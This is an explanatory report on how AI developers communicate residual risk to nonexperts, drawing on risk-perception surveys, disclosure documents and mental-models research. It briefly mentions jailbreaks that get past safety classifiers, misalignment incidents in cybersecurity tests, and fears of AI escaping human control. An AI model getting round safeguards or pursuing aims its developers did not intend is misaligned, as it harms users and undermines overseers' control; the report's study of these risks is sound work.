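# Communicating the remaining risks of advanced AI systems to nonexperts

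## What residual risk is, who reports it and what counts as a better judgement

The residual risk of an AI system is the risk that remains after its developer has applied safeguards. Developers describe this risk to the public in anything from a one-line notice under a chat window to a report of more than a hundred pages. Users, journalists, legislators and regulators, few of whom have technical training, must judge the risk largely from what the developer tells them. The field of risk communication, which developed around hazards such as nuclear power, chemicals and medicines, addresses how to explain risks well. Its researchers study how people perceive hazards, how they think a hazard can cause harm (their mental model) and how well they handle numbers (their numeracy).

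### Risk and residual risk

The standard safety vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk in nearly the same way but includes good consequences as well as bad ones. Other standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the ISO/IEC definition for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) because the main aim there is to protect people from harm.

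People often combine the probability and severity of a harm by multiplying them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 10 people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring 10,000 people both come to 0.01 expected injuries. Many readers would still want to know which of the two they face, which the product alone doesn't show.

ISO/IEC define residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place. Some risk always remains because every product contains hazards. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and say that what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. They warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise avoiding the word where possible and naming the aim instead, such as "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

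A recent release illustrates all the steps. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released a single model with two levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). One hazard is the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. The harm might be a criminal breaking into a hospital's records. As a safeguard, Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 behind classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block the risky ones. Some risk remains because someone may find a jailbreak, a way of putting requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but one may still exist. Anthropic also chose to let any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in this area,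 so more depends on the vetting. The residual risk therefore differs between the two configurations even though the hazard is the same, and a statement about the risk of "the model" is incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards and users it covers.

ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. In the example, vetting reduces exposure, classifiers make the event less likely, and quickly repairing the flawed software limits the damage. All three are hard to estimate for a new technology. ISO/IEC note that a small number of accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk, and NIST add that being unable to measure an AI risk properly does not mean the risk is either high or low.

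Users can reduce risk too. *Residual risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's official vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's own. For example, a developer may make a chatbot less likely to give the wrong dose of a medicine, and a user who checks the leaflet lowers the risk further. A disclaimer (a short standing notice in a product, such as "AI can make mistakes") is therefore both a message about residual risk and a last safeguard, which works only if people act on it. ISO/IEC rank information for users below safe design and below guards and protective devices because people might not follow it, and they forbid suppliers to use it as a substitute for either.

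### The documents a nonexpert may meet

Five kinds of document carry most of what developers disclose about risk.

| Document | Purpose | Writer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Reminds people, inside the product, that outputs can be wrong | The company that runs the product | Every user |
| Model card | Describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits | The model's developer | Researchers and people who build on the model |
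| System card | Reports capability and safety tests of a frontier model and its safeguards at release | The developer | Researchers, business customers, journalists, officials |
| Risk report | Argues, at intervals, how much serious risk the developer's systems pose as a whole | The developer's specialists, with executives' approval | Outside reviewers, officials, journalists, the developer's own staff |
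| Safety case | Argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The developer or operator | Whoever decides whether that use may go ahead |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). This short document would accompany each trained model and give its intended uses and separate test results for different groups of people, so that others could see where the model worked badly.

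The risk report is much newer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets the rules for Anthropic's risk reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, whereas a system card comes out with a release. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. The drafters must estimate the "leftover risk" after safeguards for each route to catastrophe they consider. They must also say whether they believe the benefits justify the risks they have identified.

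The policy distinguishes absolute risk, which is the whole danger that a system poses, from marginal risk, which is how much the system adds to dangers that other developers' systems already create. A nonexpert could easily miss this distinction and take "we add little" to mean "the danger is small". Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own addition may be small.

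Anthropic published the first report under these rules in February 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases the assessment of misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This format is close to that of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but they are less settled in AI. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

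In nearly all these documents the developer is reporting on itself, even where a law obliges it to disclose. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that risk reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review helps to a limited extent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review gives the public a second expert reading of the argument but no new measurements. They also state that Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and their conclusions did not change during its review.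 They expect different terms in future.

### Three readers and their decisions

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies report so that readers can make informed decisions, and that different decisions require different information. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies and is a client of Allison-Hope's.) They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Technical benchmark scores may be material to an AI researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to a policymaker.

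Three decisions matter most for residual risk. A user has to decide whether to rely on an answer, and needs to know how often answers of this kind are wrong, what the consequences of an error would be and how to check the answer. A citizen or journalist has to decide what to think of a company or the technology, perhaps before voting or writing a headline. It helps them to know the overall level of risk, how sure the developer is, who else has examined it and what has changed. An official has to decide whether to permit a system, restrict it or open an investigation, and needs enough of the underlying argument to find its weak points, along with some idea of what each option would achieve.

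The same sentence can be useless to one of these readers and important to another. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe can't use that information. A journalist can report the change, though it is easy to overstate, and an official has grounds to ask for the incident records.

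### What a study can measure

Researchers who compare ways of presenting risk can measure at least six outcomes:

- Comprehension, meaning whether readers can state correctly what the message means. Someone who has read that a filter missed 3 per cent should be able to say 3 per cent of what. That "of what" is the reference class.
- Calibrated judgement, in which a reader's level of concern or confidence matches the evidence.
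- Appropriate reliance, which is using an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- Quality of a decision, meaning whether people choose the option that the evidence and their own aims favour.
- Trust, usually a rating of how far people believe or would depend on the system or the company.
- Preference, or which version people like best or find clearest.

Calibration is the most difficult of these to score. For everyday errors, researchers can count how often a chatbot is wrong and compare the count with what people expect, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have not happened. They can use expert opinion as the benchmark instead, though experts disagree and may all be wrong. A more modest test is to vary the evidence and check whether people who read about a weak safeguard end up more worried than people who read about a strong one. Neither test requires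 readers to agree with the developer, whose conclusion may go beyond its evidence.

Helping people calibrate their judgement is worth the effort because both too much and too little trust in AI can do harm. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibrated understanding of failures and risks as critical for both responsible use and governance. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output uncritically. A notice that made people reject every output would eliminate this bias, but it would also make the tool useless to them.

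A change in trust therefore does not show that judgement has improved. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones accepts 90 per cent of each. She uses 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so she handles 74 of the 100 well. A warning then makes her more suspicious of every answer, and she accepts only 70 per cent. She now uses 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so she trusts the chatbot less but handles only 62 answers well. The warning could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as losing a right one, because she avoids 4 more wrong answers but loses 16 right ones. A better warning would make her reject more of the wrong answers while she kept using the right ones.

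Preference is even weaker evidence. People may like a page because it is short, looks official or makes them feel calm, whether or not they understand it. They may, however, be more willing to read a format they prefer.

These measures reflect the difference between informing people and persuading them. Informing gives readers the means to reach whatever judgement the evidence supports, while persuading steers them towards a judgement chosen beforehand. Reassurance is persuasion towards calm. An experiment can distinguish informing from persuading by testing a format with both good and bad news. If the format informs, concern rises with the bad news and falls with the good. If concern falls in both cases, the format reassures, and if it rises in both, the format alarms. Persuasion can be legitimate, as when a health service urges people to stop smoking, but an AI developer has a commercial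 interest in what readers conclude.

### How to read an experimental result

In an experiment with random assignment, chance decides which participants see which version of a message. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, education, prior opinions and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the message. Without random assignment, a comparison can mislead because the groups may already differ. For example, people who choose to open a system card probably already knew more about AI than people who don't.

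The effect size d expresses how large the difference is. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose readers of a new label average 6.4 on a ten-point quiz, readers of the old one average 6.0, and scores typically fall 2 points from their group's average. Then d is 0.2. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the new label's readers score above the old label's average, compared with 50 per cent if the new label had no effect. At 0.5, about 69 per cent do.

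A confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, the interval around a d of 0.2 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48. That range is consistent with either a slightly harmful label or one with a nearly medium benefit, so it would be a mistake to report that the label "has no effect" just because the interval includes zero. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes both zero and a medium effect.

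## Surveys: how the public and experts see AI risk

People who read a developer's risk disclosure usually already have a view of AI, and a disclosure that doesn't address their concerns may teach them nothing. For nearly fifty years, psychologists have used surveys to study why some hazards frighten people far more than one would expect from the number of deaths they cause. Their best-known tool, the psychometric method, turns people's ratings of many hazards into a map.

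### From ratings to a map

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

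Researchers using the method average the answers, so that each hazard has one score for each quality. They then look for qualities whose scores rise and fall together. If people rate mostly the same hazards as uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, the three scores carry nearly the same information. Researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find such groups of qualities and replace each group with a single score, or factor.

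In later and larger studies, two factors accounted for most of the pattern. The dread factor reflects how catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary a hazard seems. The unknown-risk factor reflects how new, unobservable and poorly understood by science it seems, and how delayed its effects seem. Paul Slovic published a map in 1987 that placed 81 hazards by their scores on the two factors. Nuclear reactor accidents are high on both and bicycles are low on both. Handguns are high on dread but low on unknown risk, and microwave ovens, still fairly new at the time, are the reverse.

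Slovic reported that dread mattered most to laypeople's judgements of risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier they judged it and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' judgements followed the number of deaths per year much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth.

The map also helps explain why some small accidents have large effects. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power followed. Slovic argued that people read an accident as a signal of future risk. They learn little about future crashes from one more train crash, but a minor failure in a poorly understood system may mean that worse is coming.

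This reaction can be rational. Suppose a new technology is either sound, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, or unsound, with a 20 per cent chance, and people think it 90 per cent likely to be sound. They should put the chance of an accident in the first year at 2.9 per cent. If one happens, the probability that the technology is unsound rises from 10 to 69 per cent, and the chance of an accident the following year rises to about 14 per cent. On a railway with a century of records, one more accident would barely change the estimate. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it raised its misalignment assessment from "very low" to "low".

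### Where AI falls on the map

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to seven digital hazards in an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. Respondents rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated the hazard on five qualities belonging to dread and four belonging to unknown risk.

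| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI has by far the highest score for unknown risk, but only the fourth-highest for dread and the second-lowest for overall risk. Carbone and colleagues place it in the high-dread, high-unknown part of their map, but calling its dread high is generous, since the score is only slightly above 4, the middle of the scale. These workers seem to have found AI more unfamiliar than frightening. They also disagreed more about its overall risk than about any other hazard's.

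The comparison is not quite fair. The questionnaire defined malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft by the damage they do or the crimes they involve, but it defined generative AI as a technology that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Respondents were therefore comparing crimes with a tool. They might have rated fraud using faked voices, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control, very differently from generative AI.

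Carbone and colleagues also sorted the respondents into four groups, such as "Vigilant Realists" and "Concerned Bystanders", and recommend a different kind of message for each, but they did not test the messages. The groups also overlap heavily. Their average silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.10. (An IT company that employs one of the researchers paid for the study, though they state that it had no part in the design or analysis.) A more useful finding is that AI was the least familiar hazard in all four groups, including those with the most self-rated expertise in cybersecurity, so a developer can't assume that only novices find AI hard to understand.

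Dread may also have more than one component. Researchers at the University at Buffalo re-examined the factors in *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), using surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. If the same holds for AI, an average dread score hides the difference between fearing a bad outcome and lacking control over exposure to it, which matters for disclosure. A person who chooses to use a chatbot and a person whose bank uses one to assess her loan may fear equally bad outcomes, but only the first can simply stop using it.

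Concern about AI in the United States has not faded as people have got used to the technology, although the unknown-risk factor suggests that it should. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed in between. Over roughly the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI stayed almost level, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). This comparison is not a conclusive test of the unknown-risk factor, because AI itself changed a great deal in those two years. People also learn little about how well scientists understand chatbots by using one every day.

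### What the factors leave unexplained

Critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg object that dread and unknown risk explain little about how any one person judges a risk. The strong relationships in the classic studies are between averages, and averaging removes the differences between people.

Carbone's figures illustrate the problem. Across the seven hazards in the table, average dread and average overall risk have a correlation of about 0.75 (where 1 is a perfect match), though seven hazards are too few for a firm estimate. Among individual respondents, the correlation was 0.47 for generative AI and between 0.26 and 0.44 for the other hazards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so dread accounts for 22 per cent of the differences in how risky respondents found generative AI. Unknown risk, with a correlation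 of −0.05, accounts for almost none.

Some of this weakness comes from the measurements, since one person's answer to one question is always noisy. But even 22 per cent may be too high, because one of the dread questions asks whether a hazard is "common" or "terrifying", and people who find something terrifying will naturally call it risky as well. The map is more useful for predicting which subjects will worry a large readership than how a particular legislator or user will react.

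### How experts and the public weigh risk and benefit

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. They rated how likely each statement was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

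On average, the academics saw less risk than the public (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5), but on some statements the difference was large and in the opposite direction.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 | 36 | 60 | 69 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 | 57 | −24 | 18 |
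| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −76 | −20 |
| divides society | 58 | 47 | 44 | 42 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 | 35 | 44 |

The academics were much less worried than the public about self-driving cars, but more worried about surveillance and social division. Both groups also rated the destruction of humanity as a lower personal risk than an AI that knows everything about them, which makes sense only if they took into account how unlikely they thought it was. A "risk" rating therefore mixes probability with severity, so if someone's rating fell after they read a disclosure, researchers couldn't tell from the rating which of the two had changed.

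Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each group's perceptions of risk and benefit contribute to its overall judgement of AI. With every rating on a scale from −1 to +1, their results come to:

Public: overall value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Experts: overall value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Perceived benefit has more weight than perceived risk in both equations, but risk has almost twice as much weight for the public as for academics. If perceived risk rises by 10 points, perceived benefit has to rise by about 5 points to keep a member of the public's overall judgement the same, and by about 3 points for an academic. The two groups could therefore read the same disclosure, agree about what it reports, and still disagree about whether the system is acceptable.

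People who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk, and the correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the academics (−0.30). Brauner and colleagues suggest that people bring the two into line to avoid mixed feelings, though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. If they are right, a release announcement that opens with medical breakthroughs may lower readers' sense of the danger without containing any information about it. A risk report that sets benefits against risks could have the same effect.

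The researchers recruited these academics through their own networks and publicly listed email addresses, and most of the academics worked in Germany. But a Pew Research Center study found a similar gap in the United States, where 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public, according to a local news report (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025)). The gap does not show who is right. Experts know more about the technology, but many have careers that depend on it, and Brauner and colleagues note that expert forecasts tend to be only slightly more accurate than lay ones.

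### What Americans think now, and whom they trust

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 9 per cent of Americans felt more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Most of the rise in concern since 2021 came in the first two years, except among adults under 30. In that group, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. Jobs are a large part of the worry, and 71 per cent of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

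Worry about catastrophe is also widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The psychometric researchers would expect this of a dreaded hazard, but these two majorities do not show that fear of AI causes the support for standards. People might want independent standards because they don't trust companies to judge the safety of their own systems.

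Americans also see more risk for society than for themselves. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49 per cent rated the risk to society at one of the top two levels, but only 24 per cent rated the risk to themselves that high. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a person with a secure job can worry about other people's jobs. Some of it may be optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things happen to others. On average, Carbone's respondents thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than people of the same age and skill, and the IT workers showed this bias most strongly. Readers may therefore agree with a general statement that users can be harmed without applying it to themselves.

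How people interpret a disclosure depends partly on whether they trust its source. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so official backing might not make a company's disclosure more credible. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans.

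*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what people distrust. In surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Americans rated AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 statements, from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. Their lowest score was 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general. The scores for AI scientists had not improved significantly since 2024.

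Walter and colleagues conclude that doubts about prudence, particularly about unintended consequences, drive the negative view of AI scientists. This is probably right but incomplete. In their data, the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.56) than for unintended consequences, and very small for cutting corners (2.80 against 2.91). People seem to doubt AI scientists' ability to foresee the effects of their work more than they suspect them of carelessness. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, nearly 70 per cent likewise expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

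A long list of benchmark results in a disclosure mainly shows the developer's competence, which the public already largely accepts. Someone who doubts the developer's foresight has more use for an account of what surprised the developer during testing, how it noticed and what it changed. Walter and colleagues recommend open, continuing assessment of how well regulation works, but they did not test whether any such information changes people's views.

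They also found much less political division over AI than over other science. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general that year and 1.32 on climate scientists in 2023. The division over AI may grow. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has barely moved from 45 per cent.

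### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This matters to developers deciding how prominently to feature catastrophic risks in a document that also covers everyday ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines about existential risk, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none.

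The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The main evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every condition of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

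Hoes and Gilardi make a good case that one set of alarming headlines does not distract people from present harms. However, they measured opinions immediately after a single exposure, and participants could report high worry about every risk at once. Legislators' time and newspaper space are limited, so catastrophic risks could still draw attention away from present harms in legislatures and the press. The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, before much of the recent attention to catastrophic risk. The results give developers no good reason to leave catastrophic risks out of a document for fear that readers will overlook everyday ones.

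Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk the least. The result may be valuable to campaigners who, like them, want more public pressure for regulation, but it is a poor guide to what a disclosure should contain, because a risk can be large even if it mobilises no one.

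### Is dread an error or a value?

Researchers and communicators have long disagreed about what to do with dread, and some treat it as a distortion. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, uses dread to explain "our excessive fear of carcinogens" and contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time. The serious practical worry behind this view is that if a society spends its money and attention on the hazards it dreads, people will die of less frightening ones that it could have prevented more cheaply. A disclosure based on this view would focus on probabilities and comparisons with familiar risks, and it would succeed if readers' estimates moved closer to those of experts.

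Slovic and others reply that the public's idea of risk is broader than the experts', and in some ways better. People care whether those exposed agreed to the risk, whether anyone can stop the harm once it starts, whether many would die at once and whether future generations would be harmed. Someone can know that two hazards have the same expected number of deaths and still want stricter rules for the one that nobody chose. A developer who accepts this view would also report who is exposed without having chosen to be, how bad the worst case is, whether the damage could be reversed, and what the developer does not understand. It must accept that some readers will understand all of this and still object.

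Ignorance alone does not seem to explain public concern about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite research on nanotechnology in which experts and the public differed in values as well as knowledge. They also cite work by Sjöberg in which attitudes and moral values shaped views of nuclear waste more than cognitive factors did, and a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. These findings suggest that giving people more facts will not always reduce their concern, though they don't show that the concern is justified.

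Dread involves both beliefs and values, and a disclosure should treat them differently. Whether operators could shut down a misbehaving system is a factual question. Readers may worry too much or too little about it, and a developer can offer evidence. How much worse it is to lose 10,000 people in one disaster than in 10,000 separate accidents is a question of value, which the developer has no special authority to answer. The belief that scientists understand a hazard poorly is largely true of frontier AI, so a disclosure that made readers feel otherwise would mislead them. If researchers count any fall in dread as a success, they cannot tell whether the disclosure corrected a mistaken belief or persuaded people to drop a legitimate objection.

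## Mental-model studies: where lay and expert pictures of AI differ

Surveys record how worried people are, but not what they think would happen. Two people may both rate AI as 6 out of 7 for risk, one because she expects chatbots to invent facts and the other because he expects AI systems to escape human control. To correct mistaken beliefs without talking people out of legitimate objections, a developer has to know what people believe. One way to find out is to study their mental models, which are their pictures of how something works and how it can cause harm.

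### From an expert diagram to a tested message

M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models approach in the 1990s. *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001), a chapter of their book *Risk Communication*, starts from the rule that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't already. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell the public, then pass the draft around the office for approval. The people who approve it may know little about the audience, and when the message fails they may conclude that the public is stupid or hysterical.

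The approach has five steps. One of its earliest subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer.

1. Draw the expert model. Using interviews with experts and the scientific literature, researchers draw an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. For radon, arrows run from uranium in the soil to the amount of gas indoors and from there to lung cancer. Cracks in the foundation, ventilation and smoking have arrows of their own, and so do the householder's decisions to test the house or install a fan.
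2. Interview lay people. The interviewer begins with open questions, such as "What can you tell me about radon?", to avoid putting expert ideas into people's heads, and asks more structured questions later. The researchers then compare each belief with the diagram and note what is missing or wrong.
3. Measure how common each belief is. Twenty interviews can reveal a misconception, but it takes a larger survey to show whether 5 or 50 per cent of people hold it.
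4. Write a message that fills the important gaps and corrects the important errors.
5. Test the message on people from the intended audience, and revise it.

Only some gaps between lay and expert understanding matter. Radon decays within days, so its level in a house drops once less gas gets in. Someone who believes the contamination is permanent may see no point in testing, because a bad result would only make the house harder to sell. Correcting that belief could change what the householder does, while explaining the chemistry of uranium probably would not.

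*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes a more formal way to choose what to tell people. Merz modelled the decision of whether to have carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck, and calculated how much learning about each possible side effect would improve a patient's choice. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff notes that this method suits people who need only a few numbers to decide. Others want to know how a risky process works, perhaps to follow a public debate about it, and may feel that this gives them a better sense of the danger than a probability would.

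The last step is the easiest for communicators to skip. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) argue that nobody can know what information people need without talking to them, or how well a message works without checking how people interpret it.

### The radon trials and what followed

Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the mental-models approach to write two brochures about radon and compared them with a widely distributed one from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). All three contained roughly the same expert facts, but the new brochures scored better on other criteria for content, structure and organisation. The researchers chose these criteria themselves, so the comparison did not show that readers would learn more.

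The companion study, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), tested the three brochures on readers. The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to read a brochure or do an unrelated task, then asked them to rate 58 statements, covering expert concepts and common misconceptions, as "true", "maybe true", "maybe false", "false" or "don't know". The students also answered seven multiple-choice questions, recalled what they had read and solved practical problems, and some thought aloud as they read. The new brochures improved knowledge. Since the EPA's brochure contained much the same facts, the selection and arrangement of the material probably made the difference. However, the same team wrote the new brochures and the test, and few undergraduates have to decide whether to fix a house.

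*Communicating radon risk effectively* describes a larger experiment with a panel of 2,300 homeowners, who did face that decision. It compared four experimental booklets, the EPA's guide and a one-page fact sheet. The experimental booklets used either numbers or words, and either told readers what to do or helped them weigh the matter. The fact sheet did badly on every criterion, but no booklet was best on all of them. A booklet that relied on words produced the largest gain in quiz scores, while the two with numbers brought homeowners' sense of the risk closer to the level measured in their own homes. Higher quiz scores therefore didn't guarantee better calibrated judgement, and calibration matters more for residual risk.

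Few researchers have tested messages written with the mental models approach. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the approach but only 12 in which researchers wrote a message and tested it. Five of the 12 reported random assignment, and only four tested the message on its intended audience. All 12 found a benefit on at least one measure, but this was an easy standard to meet because most used several measures. In two, the message did not improve knowledge significantly more than a competing message did. Studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

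The evidence is good enough to recommend interviewing readers before writing for them. It is much weaker on whether the full five steps work better than a less laborious way of writing carefully, because the reviewed papers rarely described how the competing messages had been developed.

### Which AI failures people think of

Li and colleagues adapted the early steps for generative AI, using a written survey instead of interviews. They began with a taxonomy of failure modes, the recurring ways AI systems cause harm. For each of 12 failure modes they wrote two scenarios, most of them about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, and eight specialists in responsible AI checked them. In August 2025 they randomly assigned each of 960 Americans to one scenario. About half read only what someone was using Waso for and described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong and judged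 how likely it was.

| Failure | Share who mentioned it when explaining their opinion of AI's capabilities | Share who mentioned it when asked what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| Poor or unsatisfactory output | 10.5% | 27.8% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | Rarely | Rarely |
| Failure to explain a model's capabilities and limits | Rarely | Rarely |
| Malicious use | Rarely | Rarely |

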